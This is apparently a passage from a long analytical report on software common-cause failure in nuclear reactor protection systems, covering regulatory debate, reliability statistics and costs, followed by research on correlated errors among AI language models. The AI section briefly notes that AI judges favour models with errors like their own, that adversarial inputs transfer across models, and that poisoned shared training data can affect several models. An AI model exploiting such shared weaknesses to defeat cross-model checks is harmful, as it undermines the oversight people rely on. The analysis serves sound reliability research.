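|---|---|---|
| Protection system | Microprocessors | Reactor trip and emergency cooling for all events |
| Safety automation system | Microprocessors of a different make | Backs up the protection system for frequent events |
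| Hardwired backup system | FPGAs | Backs up every automatic reactor trip |
| Manual controls | Hardwired | Let operators start safety functions |

The term "hardwired" is misleading here. Wood and colleagues counted the FPGA-based system as a backup without software, but the task force, like the NRC, treats the logic in such chips as software. The Finnish design therefore avoided a shared microprocessor program, but its FPGA logic, as planned then, still had to be justified as sound, a problem the British backup avoided.

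The regulators later compared their experience through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), in which they shared reviews of new reactors. The Chinese, Finnish, French, Swedish and British regulators support MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). They found no significant problems in the EPR's main safety computer platform. Most of the difficulties were in the connections between systems, and the designers modified parts of the original design to increase independence.

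The members had expected to review one standard design, but the Finnish, French, British and Chinese versions differed, especially in their backups. The reasons included different national requirements and safety classes, and the preferences of customers and designers.

They considered backup systems useful as long as these did not make the plant too complex. But they warned that adding a system does not always improve safety, because it requires more maintenance and calibration. In their experience, mistakes in that work, rather than design errors, cause most common-cause faults in safety systems. That is a good reason to keep a backup simple, though operating records would seldom reveal a design error that only a rare accident triggers.

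### France, South Korea and Japan

Other countries have built much smaller backups. At France's Chooz B, which entered service in 1996, the designers put the backup functions in the plant's general control system, which uses a different make of microprocessor from the protection system's. A risk study showed that losing feedwater would be particularly dangerous if the protection system failed, so the backup responds to low water in the steam generators.

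South Korea's Ulchin 5 and 6, which entered service in 2004 and 2005, have a diverse protection system with two channels that must agree before it acts. It trips the reactor when coolant pressure is too high and starts auxiliary feedwater when the water level in a steam generator is low. The controls for individual pumps and valves also use a different make of processor. Operators can still start that equipment through hardwired controls if a defect disables the main system.

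Japanese practice relies more on preventing defects. Japanese companies introduced digital equipment gradually, starting with auxiliary systems in the 1980s, and developed simple program structures that are easier to check. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7, an analog system provides limited backup for shutting down the reactor, and operators have hardwired switches for several essential actions. Unlike Sizewell B, these units have no second automatic system that covers all the frequent events.

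### Limiting the claim or assuming the failure

The two approaches can give different answers for the same plant. If a large pipe break occurs twice in a million years and the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the two would coincide only twice in 10 billion years, so the plant needs no second system for that break under the illustrative target. A U.S. applicant using the traditional method must still show that the plant can cope with the combination, however rare the break.

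The American risk-informed option is closer to the British method because it also starts from the frequency of events, but its simplest form assumes that the software will fail. Under that assumption, the hypothetical plant in the discussion of risk models exceeded the core damage limit a hundredfold when it lost its automatic reactor trip. If the applicant could use the failure probability of 1 in 10,000 that the task force's members may accept, the added core damage frequency would be 1 in 100 million per year, well below the limit.

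A reliability limit is therefore not always the stricter rule. It allows an owner to take credit for software where NRC staff would be reluctant to accept it, provided that tests and other evidence support the claimed reliability. In the feedwater example, the limit leads to a second system because the target counts only automatic protection, while the American calculation also takes credit for the plant's other equipment and its operators.

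If regulators set a reliability limit, the decision depends on whether a program's failure probability really is as low as 1 in 10,000 in a rare accident, whose conditions tests may not reproduce faithfully. If they assume the software fails, the decision depends on whether analysts have found every hidden dependency, which was the difficulty with the EPR's connections between control and safety systems.

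## The dispute over need and cost

American reactors have used computers in their protection systems since the late 1970s. Industry engineers see the record since then as evidence that plants seldom need a diverse backup. NRC staff think there is too little experience to estimate how often such software fails.

### What plants have reported

Four reviews of this experience differ in who carried them out and what they counted. EPRI examined events from 1987 to 2006. Brookhaven National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, searched owners' event reports from 2005 to 2016. Liu and Ma summarize both in their own study for the NRC.

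John Bickel, an independent consultant, reviewed the core protection calculators at seven reactors designed by Combustion Engineering. These computers trip the reactor if the fuel comes too close to overheating. His article in Nuclear Engineering International, *Digital I&C is safe enough*, lists no sponsor. *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, describes the record of Teleperm XS, a computer platform that their employer, AREVA, made for protection systems.

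| Review | Material | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 49 events in safety-related digital systems | Defects present in redundant channels | 27 |
| EPRI | The same 49 events | Actual common-cause failures of a whole system | None |
| Brookhaven | 97 digital events, in safety-related and other systems | Potential or confirmed common-cause failures | 18 |
| Bickel | 208 event reports from 1979 to 2008 | Common-cause failures, including calibration errors | 40, including one latent software error |
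| Enzinna and colleagues | 250 million hours of processor operation | Software common-cause failures | None |

The counts range from zero to 40 partly because the reviewers used different definitions. EPRI found no shared defect that disabled a whole safety system. Bickel's count of 40 includes problems that affected several channels without necessarily stopping the reactor from tripping.

EPRI's 27 shared defects can support either side. In each case, redundant channels had the same defect, but the system as a whole did not fail. Optimists can credit simple designs and independent channels. Skeptics can reply that a common-cause failure needs both a defect and a trigger, and that these systems already had the defect.

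Only one of the safety-related events was a potential system-level failure caused by software. Under certain conditions, a flaw in an automatic self-test could have blocked the signals that start safety injection, though operators could have started it by hand. The description closely matches the Turkey Point load sequencer. Hardware faults, human errors and poor procedures caused more of the safety-related events than software design did.

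EPRI also found 77 shared defects among 273 events (28%) in equipment that is not safety-related, compared with 55% for the safety systems. The safety systems' higher share may simply reflect their design, since they have more identical channels in which a defect can repeat.

Some of Brookhaven's 18 events have little to do with software. At Oconee 2 in 2011, for example, a wrong torque value kept valves that should have sealed the containment from closing, and a diverse trip computer would not have helped.

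Most of Bickel's 40 events also had ordinary causes. Technicians miscalibrated several neutron detectors against the plant's heat measurements, temperature sensors responded more slowly as they drifted, and engineers entered wrong or outdated setpoints. He concludes that such causes outnumber software errors by more than 30 to 1.

An update introduced the one software error. In the original design, a failed sensor raised an alarm and operators put its channel into the tripped state. The updated version switched to a backup sensor and, if that failed too, kept using the last good reading. With several failed sensors, the program could have relied on an old reading indefinitely. Testing before release missed the error, and reviewers found it after the software had run for more than 2,700 hours. The sensors never failed in the necessary combination, so the error had no effect on safety.

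The only software case in Bickel's data may be hard to classify. Bickel's references identify it as a 2005 report on inoperable core protection calculators. Brookhaven lists a 2005 problem with the same equipment at Palo Verde 2 as a hardware failure that could have affected several channels. If these are the same event, the two reviewers classified it differently.

Software accounts for a larger share of failures in more recent data, but those data cover a wider range of equipment. Liu and Ma found 43 digital failures among 1,580 event reports from 2016 to 2023, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. Turbine and feedwater controls accounted for about 40% of the 43, and the reactor protection system for about 7%. Digital failures caused 19 of roughly 340 unexpected reactor trips in those years.

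The industry's own failure database has more events but less detail. Liu and Ma identified 636 possible digital failures in its records from 1997 to 2023. The cause was unknown for 89% of the hardware failures and 61% of the software failures, so nobody can reliably count common causes from these records.

Reports can also miss digital equipment that the owner does not know about. Liu and Ma describe a European study of events from 2013 to 2018 in which a plant discovered embedded software in the relays that controlled its emergency diesel generators, years after installing the relays. Until then, its engineers would have had no reason to analyze them for a software CCF.

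### What zero failures can prove

A record without failures cannot show that failures are impossible, but it limits how frequent they can be. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent. The chance that it survives n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

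(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An engineer who has seen n demands and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. If n is a number of hours, the same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate per hour. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

For Teleperm, the answer depends heavily on what counts as one trial. Enzinna and colleagues report that more than 60 reactors have used the platform, over about 20 years. If 60 reactors had used it for the full 20 years, that would be 1,200 reactor-years, but the true figure is probably lower because owners installed the systems gradually.

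| What counts as one trial | Exposure without failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of one processor | 250 million | 1 failure in 83 million processor-hours |
| One year of one reactor | About 1,200 | 1 failure in 400 reactor-years |
| One real demand, if each reactor has one a year | About 1,200 | 1 failure in 400 demands |

For common-cause failure, the first row makes the record look much stronger than it is. Processors in one plant run the same software at the same time, so running 20 of them for an hour does not give 20 independent chances to see a shared failure. Counting by reactor weakens the bound by a factor of more than 20.

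Operating hours also provide little evidence about a defect that only an accident can trigger. Enzinna and colleagues answer this objection well for one part of the software, the operating system. Teleperm repeats the same cycle of work whatever the plant is doing, with a constant load on its communication links and fixed use of memory. An accident therefore puts no more stress on the operating system than normal running does, which makes normal running a fair test. They use the 95% bound for the operating system on this basis.

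They do not extend the argument to the application software, which decides when to trip. In an accident, this software may receive combinations of readings that it has never processed. To estimate its reliability, they rely on expert judgment and on the target ranges in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. In early studies, they assigned a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand to a simple trip on one measurement, and 2 in 100,000 to a trip on two measurements. They assumed that redundant channels with the same software all fail together.

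Operating experience could confirm a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand only after about 300,000 demands without a failure. The IEC ranges are targets for how carefully engineers develop a system, not measurements of how often finished software fails. According to Bickel, British regulators challenged claims of 1 in 100,000 for Teleperm and 1 in 10,000 for its backup. Multiplying the two to get 1 in a billion also assumes that the systems fail independently.

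Changing a program weakens the evidence from its earlier operation. Enzinna and colleagues cite an estimate that maintenance and updates after installation introduce about 36% of failures in digital control equipment in general. Such a change introduced the error in the core protection calculators.

### Bickel's case for a modest target

Bickel agrees that figures such as 1 in a billion are unrealistic, but he concludes that plants do not need them. The reactor also fails to shut down if its control rods jam, and no improvement in the electronics can prevent that. He writes the probability of a failed shutdown as:

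P(no shutdown) = (sensors + logic + breakers) × operators + control rods

Each term is a failure probability. He uses 1 in 10,000 for the sensors, 14 in a million for the breakers, 1 in 100 for the operators and 1.2 in a million for the rods. These values give the following results:

| Probability that the digital logic fails | Failed shutdowns per million demands, with operators | Without operators |
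|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 102 | About 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | About 1,100 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 7.3 | 615 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 215 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 | 125 |

Bickel put a range of logic failure probabilities into risk models for plants of this design. Lowering the probability below about 5 in 10,000 did not measurably reduce core damage frequency, so he proposes that value as the target. The chance of a failed shutdown still falls by about two-thirds between the row for that value and the last row, but by then most of the plant's total risk comes from other kinds of accident.

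The target depends on the operators. Without them, a logic failure probability of 5 in 10,000 makes a failed shutdown more than 80 times as likely. Operators can provide the factor of 100 only if they have enough time, trustworthy displays and a manual trip that bypasses the failed equipment. Bickel's formula therefore already includes a diverse means of shutdown, which is manual action by the operators. He notes that a fully diverse automatic system could replace the operators in the formula.

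He also estimates how much the one known software error contributed to failure on demand. Eight combinations of sensor failures could have triggered it, each with a probability of 8.4 in 10,000. Errors of this kind appeared about once in a million hours, and this one lasted 2,700 hours. Multiplying these figures gives about 18 in a million, well below his target.

That calculation covers a defect that reviewers found. If the error had stayed hidden for ten years of operation instead of 2,700 hours, the same formula would give about 6 in 10,000, slightly above the target. Bickel raises the question of longer exposure. He also reports that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert panel that advises the Commission, objected that the method does not suit latent software errors. He accepts that estimating undiscovered errors is mostly a matter of judgment.

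His best argument concerns the equipment that computers replace. He describes two design errors in relay circuits at the Millstone 1 reactor that went unnoticed for about ten years, during which the conditions that would trigger them never occurred. A risk study of the plant found them in the early 1980s. Because of the first error, a single faulty relay could have stopped the plant from reconnecting its high-voltage equipment after a power loss. In the second, crossed wires would have sent emergency cooling water into the broken pipe loop instead of the intact one.

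Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* also treats common-cause failure as a credible threat in well-established analog designs. These examples weaken any claim that old equipment has no hidden design errors. They do not show that analog and digital systems carry equal risk, since digital systems can run many more functions on shared software.

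### The industry's case

NEI made the fullest industry case in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), while the staff were preparing to revise the policy. Campbell wrote on behalf of NEI's members, who include plant owners and reactor designers and would save money if the rules required fewer backups.

Campbell argued that the 1993 policy was written when the nuclear industry had little experience with digital equipment, few standards for it, and little guidance on developing software. Since then, standards bodies have filled the gaps in standards and guidance, and the aviation, chemical, car and defense industries have used digital safety systems widely. In his view, relying on diversity alone is no longer necessary.

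This argument is persuasive about standards but less so about experience, because Campbell himself describes the use of digital technology in nuclear safety applications as limited. Better development methods should reduce the number of defects, but they don't measure how many remain.

He also argued that backups can do harm because they need extra equipment, engineering and maintenance and make the plant more complex. He cited aviation experts who linked the complexity of diverse systems to errors that led to accidents. The higher cost discourages owners from replacing obsolete analog equipment with digital systems that test themselves, give staff more information and do not drift.

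As evidence of the benefits, Campbell reported one utility's results after it installed digital controls:

| Upgrade | Reduction in associated reactor trips |
|---|---|
| Feedwater controls, boiling-water reactors | 95% |
| Turbine controls, boiling-water reactors | 83% |
| Turbine controls, pressurized-water reactors | 74% |

Fewer trips improve safety because the protection system is needed less often. But these control systems are not safety-related, and the utility installed them while the 1993 policy was in force. The figures show that digital equipment can reduce trips, but not that the diversity requirement hindered its use. They also come from a single utility, which Campbell does not name.

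Campbell also argued that a backup built to the same requirements as the main system repeats any errors in them. He cited an EPRI study that found that such errors were the leading contributor to the plant events it examined. He preferred hazard analysis, and described trials in which engineering teams received real designs without being told about their known defects. The teams found the defects, including some that a traditional diversity assessment had not dealt with effectively.

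Those trials are better evidence than a claim that the method is sound in principle, but Campbell does not say how many teams and designs were involved or how many defects were missed. The designs contained known errors, so the trials cannot show how well the method finds unknown ones. Shared requirements are a reason to choose a more diverse backup as well as a reason to do without one.

Campbell argued that because Criterion 22 requires "design techniques, such as functional diversity", diversity is an example and not the only permitted method. He concluded that the Commission could accept other measures without changing any regulation. His sample policy would have let applicants choose measures in proportion to risk. It would not have required diverse means or set a separate requirement for diverse controls in the control room.

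### The replies and the vote

Dorman, of the NRC staff, agreed that digital technology increases reliability and has safety benefits, and he proposed letting applicants rely on measures other than diversity. He disagreed that the old policy had failed, saying the NRC had used it successfully.

Dorman refused to accept numerical credit for design techniques in the most important systems, partly because present risk models leave out the hardware and software components inside digital systems and so cannot compare one technique with another. A hazard analysis might prevent many defects, but the staff would have no reliable way to turn that into a lower probability of failure. He promised that if future experience justified such figures, the staff would inform the Commission before accepting them.

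The disagreement extended beyond NEI and the staff. *Summary of the Public Comment Gathering Meeting* (Jain, 2022) records comments from a February 2022 meeting with more than 100 participants. One commenter wanted the NRC to set a reliability value at which a digital CCF becomes acceptable. Another thought reliability goals were unnecessary in a plant that already has redundancy and defense in depth. Others asked how much risk the agency was already accepting and how it would treat accidents that are very unlikely but severe.

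The ACRS supported the staff. In ACRS's *SECY-22-0076, “Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures”* (2022), a letter to the Commission's chair, it called the proposal a reasonable approach to deciding when a plant needs diversity. It also listed ways of failing that software introduces:

- The program performs an unused, unintended or prohibited function.
- A processor locks up without any sign that it has stopped.
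- The computer does not finish all its safety functions within one operating cycle.

The committee relied first on a sound design with independent divisions, predictable processing, defense in depth, diversity and control over outside access, rather than on a second automatic system. It also wanted operators to have a manual way, independent of software, to shut down the reactor and start safety equipment. This is close to Bickel's formula, in which much of the protection comes from the operator's separate path.

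The ACRS feared that the new text would make this last requirement less clear, because it left out earlier passages on how the manual controls should work. The committee asked the Commission to confirm that any part of the 1993 policy the staff had not changed would still apply. The staff had already told the committee that this was their understanding, and the NRC later took the same position in its instructions to reviewers.

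The NRC commissioners approved the proposal with edits, and the agency released their vote record, *VR-SECY-22-0076*, on May 25, 2023. Under the new policy, the NRC can accept other measures in place of a diverse means, which was NEI's main point. But the commissioners kept a specific requirement for diverse displays and controls, which NEI's sample policy had left out.

Two months after the vote, NEI's 2023 guidance still described digital CCF as a significant technical and regulatory issue that the industry must overcome to modernize its plants. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) wrote in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the reliability of digital systems remains difficult to quantify because operating experience is limited and engineers do not classify failures consistently. Liu and Ma work for Idaho National Laboratory, and Lane works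 for the NRC.

### Oconee, Diablo Canyon and Limerick

Owners of operating American plants have taken few digital protection systems through a full NRC review. Enzinna and colleagues, whose company's platform was installed at Oconee in South Carolina, call that project the first full-scale digital replacement of both the reactor trip system and the engineered safety features actuation system in the United States. The project required a new kind of reliability model, which the owner later added to the plant's overall risk model.

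Constellation, which owns the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, also claims a first for its digital protection project, which the NRC approved around January 2026. If Oconee's project was a full replacement, as Enzinna and colleagues say, Limerick's cannot be the first full replacement. It could still be the first at a plant with boiling-water reactors, for instance, since Oconee has pressurized-water reactors.

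The NRC's review took about two years for Oconee (2008 to 2010), about five for Diablo Canyon in California (2011 to 2016) and more than three for Limerick (2022 to early 2026). All three owners applied while the 1993 policy was in force. The reviews covered each entire design, including its software development, communications and hardware, so their length does not show how much time the diversity requirement added.

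Diversity's share of modernization costs is also unknown. Campbell calls the cost of diversity a barrier but gives no dollar figure. A useful estimate would compare the cost of the same project with and without the backup, counting the extra analysis, testing, training and maintenance over the life of the plant as well as the purchase price. Without such an estimate, the claim that diversity has made modernization too expensive for owners is plausible but unproven.

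### What a backup might be worth

Even if the price of a backup were known exactly, whether it is worth buying would still depend on how likely the main software is to fail and how well the plant could cope without the backup.

Consider again the imaginary plant that loses its feedwater once in 10 years. Suppose it has 30 years left to run, a core damage accident would cost $50 billion, and a new backup would fail on 2 demands in 100. The expected savings from the backup, without discounting future losses, would then be:

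| Probability of the software CCF on demand | If everything else fails 1 time in 1,000 | If everything else fails 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $150 million | $15 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 1 in 400 | $370,000 | $37 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $15,000 | $1.5 million |

All the inputs are invented, but the spread explains much of the dispute. An engineer who puts the software failure probability at 1 in 10,000 and trusts the plant's other equipment would spend almost nothing on a backup, while a reviewer who assumes failure is certain could justify an expensive one. At the same software failure probability, a plant that already has diverse equipment, such as the systems required by the 1984 rule, gains a hundredth as much from a backup as a plant with little else to rely on.

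Delay matters too, as Campbell argues, because the old system stays in service while engineers design the backup. Suppose the owner could install a new system now without a backup and run it for 33 years, or wait three years and run it with a backup for 30. If the old system fails with probability p_old and the new one with probability p_new, the total risk is proportional to:

- Install now: 33 × p_new
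- Wait for the backup: 3 × p_old + 30 × 0.02 × p_new

Waiting is safer unless the old system is more than about 11 times as likely to fail as the new one. That threshold falls as the delay gets longer.

Nobody has shown that old protection systems are generally that much worse. A Norwegian handbook of data for offshore oil and gas equipment, which Liu and Ma cite, suggests the opposite for hardware. Its figures for input, logic and output add up to 8 dangerous failures per million hours for a programmable safety system and 0.1 for a hardwired one. The figures for control logic rest largely on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgment, and they leave out many design and installation errors. They also do not cover decades-old cabinets with drifting parts and few spares. An owner would need the plant's own maintenance records to assess those.

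## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Nuclear engineers have few software failures to study, but current AI models make enough mistakes on test questions for researchers to measure how often two models fail together. Most of this research is on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Models from different companies share more mistakes than they would if they failed independently, but researchers disagree about why.

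### Copies of one model

A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the instructions it receives with each input. Copies of one model have the same weights and usually similar prompts, and an update changes all of them. They are like four reactor divisions running the same program, so an input that causes an error in one copy may also cause errors in the others.

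Copies of a language model behave less alike than copies of a trip program, because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so one copy may answer a question correctly while another gets it wrong. Failure is also a matter of degree, since a model may get the same question wrong three times in ten, or give an answer that is only partly wrong.

This randomness removes only a small part of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 for two answers from one model and 0.59 for answers from two different models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives 0.68 for repeated answers from one model and 0.47 for models from different families.

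Agreement among answers can therefore be weak evidence that they are right. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical test sets, and 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. An instruction to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 votes. Adding retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. A second kind of sensor can likewise add information that reveals an error a second program misses.

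### Measuring the overlap between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford project.

| Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Observed average | Pairs above chance |
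|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% | 100% |
| HELM | 33% | 60% | 97.5% |

They also found correlated errors in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The multiple-choice figures help show whether comparing two answers would reveal a mistake, but they don't show how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and fail independently, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An earlier measure, error consistency, compares the observed match with that figure:

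κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail on the same questions. Goel and colleagues' version, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

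One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues also found that shared errors increased with accuracy, even after they accounted for developer and architecture (the design of the model's network).

Models from the same developer are only somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes than models from different developers. In Kim and colleagues' data, a shared developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on HELM. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found error correlations of 0.40 within model families and 0.38 between them on one difficult test, and 0.53 and 0.46 on an easier mixture. Buying from another company therefore removes only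 a small part of the overlap. Preckshot similarly gave little credit for using a different brand of computer.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, questioned what such figures mean. Some questions are hard for almost every model, so models may fail together without having anything else in common. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed data from the same two sources with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Much of the excess overlap disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

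But they had to estimate the difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, their method attributed the shared errors to hard questions, and the models looked almost unrelated. The overlap reappeared as they added other companies' models. They concluded that the answer depends on the baseline and on which models are included, and they could not yet tell which explanation was right for HELM.

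This uncertainty does not make a backup any safer, because a backup that fails on a hard input has still failed. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs, failures coincide because some inputs are harder than others. The cause does affect the remedy, since if the input itself is hard, another developer's model may not help, but better information might.

Mistakes in a test's answer key could also inflate the overlap. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve, which could partly explain why the overlap rises with accuracy.

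*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) partly controls for question difficulty. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose particular wrong answers. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted, with a chance-corrected score of about 0.14 across ten benchmarks. The baseline does not fully account for questions that are hard for every model.

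They also tried to predict which pairs would share errors. They used a compression program to measure how much structure the models' replies to 100 unrelated prompts had in common, adjusting for the characters each model tends to use. The shared-error score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar replies and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors but would not eliminate them. Similarity in the meaning of the replies did not predict shared errors.

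### What several models are worth

If n models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, reported that ten AI judges, models that evaluate other models' output, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models forecasting the answers to 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

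| Task | Correlation between different models | Ten such models are worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Judging other models' output | 0.21 | 3.5 independent models |
| Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Adding models cannot raise the figure above 1/r, which is 1.3 for the forecasters.

Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a system that stopped whenever any model disagreed would miss far fewer errors than the vote. It would also often stop when the majority was right.

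Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose that three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and that each pair shares 5 of those errors:

| Arrangement of the errors | Wrong answers per model | Errors shared by each pair | Questions all three get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail on the same 5 questions, and each fails alone on 5 more | 10 | 5 | 5 |
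| Each pair fails on its own 5 questions | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Chen directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same problem. They all failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Models that make similar mistakes are also less reliable at checking each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Meta model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

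### Why models share errors

Of the possible causes of shared mistakes, common ancestry has the clearest evidence. Two Meta models in the HELM data, one of which appears to be an extension of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points.

Models from different companies can share ancestry through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists distillation, overlapping public training data and common test suites among the reasons a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and others that traced linked behavior across model families to shared training data, distillation and similar methods of shaping behavior after initial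 training. Goel and colleagues' results are consistent with the last cause, since errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors diverge.

Different models can also depend on the same service. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. An outage there could have cut off all 29, even if the models made different errors. Like a shared power supply in a reactor, this is a possible cause of joint failure, but it has not been measured.

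Attackers could exploit these shared weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail, can work against more than one model, and that corrupted shared training data can affect several models. Attackers search for ways to trigger a failure, whereas a reactor encounters the trigger of a latent defect by chance.

### Programs written by AI models

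AI makes it cheap to write many programs from one specification, which was the main expense of N-version programming. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, about 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

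Majority voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The share depended on what differed between the programs:

| What the three programs have in common or not | Same for all three | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using a different model helped most, and using a different prompt hardly helped at all. But the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 the better model scored alone. Programs that failed in different ways often had the same underlying flaw. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from one mistaken approach.

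Stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of other models in this study, contrary to what Kim and Goel and their colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference. Weak programmers, human or AI, make the same elementary mistakes, which stronger ones avoid. In a multiple-choice test, the remaining errors may be those caused by a plausible wrong option.

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding systems and admitted 48 programs after the same 200-test screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The expected number is that high only because one program failed 10,469 times. Among the 17 Rust programs, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected.

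The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. These programs failed mainly because they calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A voting group of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 31% of possible groups. Those groups fail about 419 times in a million and nearly all the others never fail, so almost no group is close to the average of 131 failures.

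### From error rates to joint errors

The most extreme overlap in the HELM data is between two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer. They gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of all questions, and both were wrong on the same questions about 22% of the time. Each model's own error rate must therefore also be about 22%, so if they had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 4.8% of questions (22% × 22%). Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

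For a more typical pair, the share of questions that both models get wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is each model's error rate and r is the correlation between their errors. The most accurate of 15 models in Chen's difficult test was wrong on 15% of questions, and the average correlation was 0.38. Two models with those values would both be wrong on 2.25% + 4.85%, or about 7.1%, of questions.

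| Pair | Each fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Writer models | 22% | 4.8% | 22% (observed) | 4.5 |
| Two models with Chen's figures | 15% | 2.3% | 7.1% (calculated) | 3.2 |
| Two of Ron and colleagues' 18 programs | 419 in a million | 0.18 in a million | 419 in a million (from the totals) | About 2,400 |

The Google and Writer models' failures overlap almost as completely as the two programs' failures do, but their ratio of actual joint failures to those expected under independence is far smaller, because that ratio cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the failure rate. Assuming independence does little harm when models fail often, since the joint failure rate is visibly high anyway, but it can underestimate that rate by a factor of thousands when failures are rare.

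### Rare failures in operation

Benchmarks measure error rates of a few percent or more, while members of the European-led regulators' task force are cautious about claims of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If two models never failed together on HELM's 14,042 questions, an analyst could be 95% confident only that they fail together less than about once in 4,700 questions. That bound would apply to real use only if the questions represented it.

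Test questions are seldom a random sample. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy, since problems that nearly every program passes or fails reveal little about how much failures overlap. This filtering is sensible for comparing models, but it changes both the error rates and the overlap, so neither applies to a system whose inputs are mostly easy and occasionally strange.

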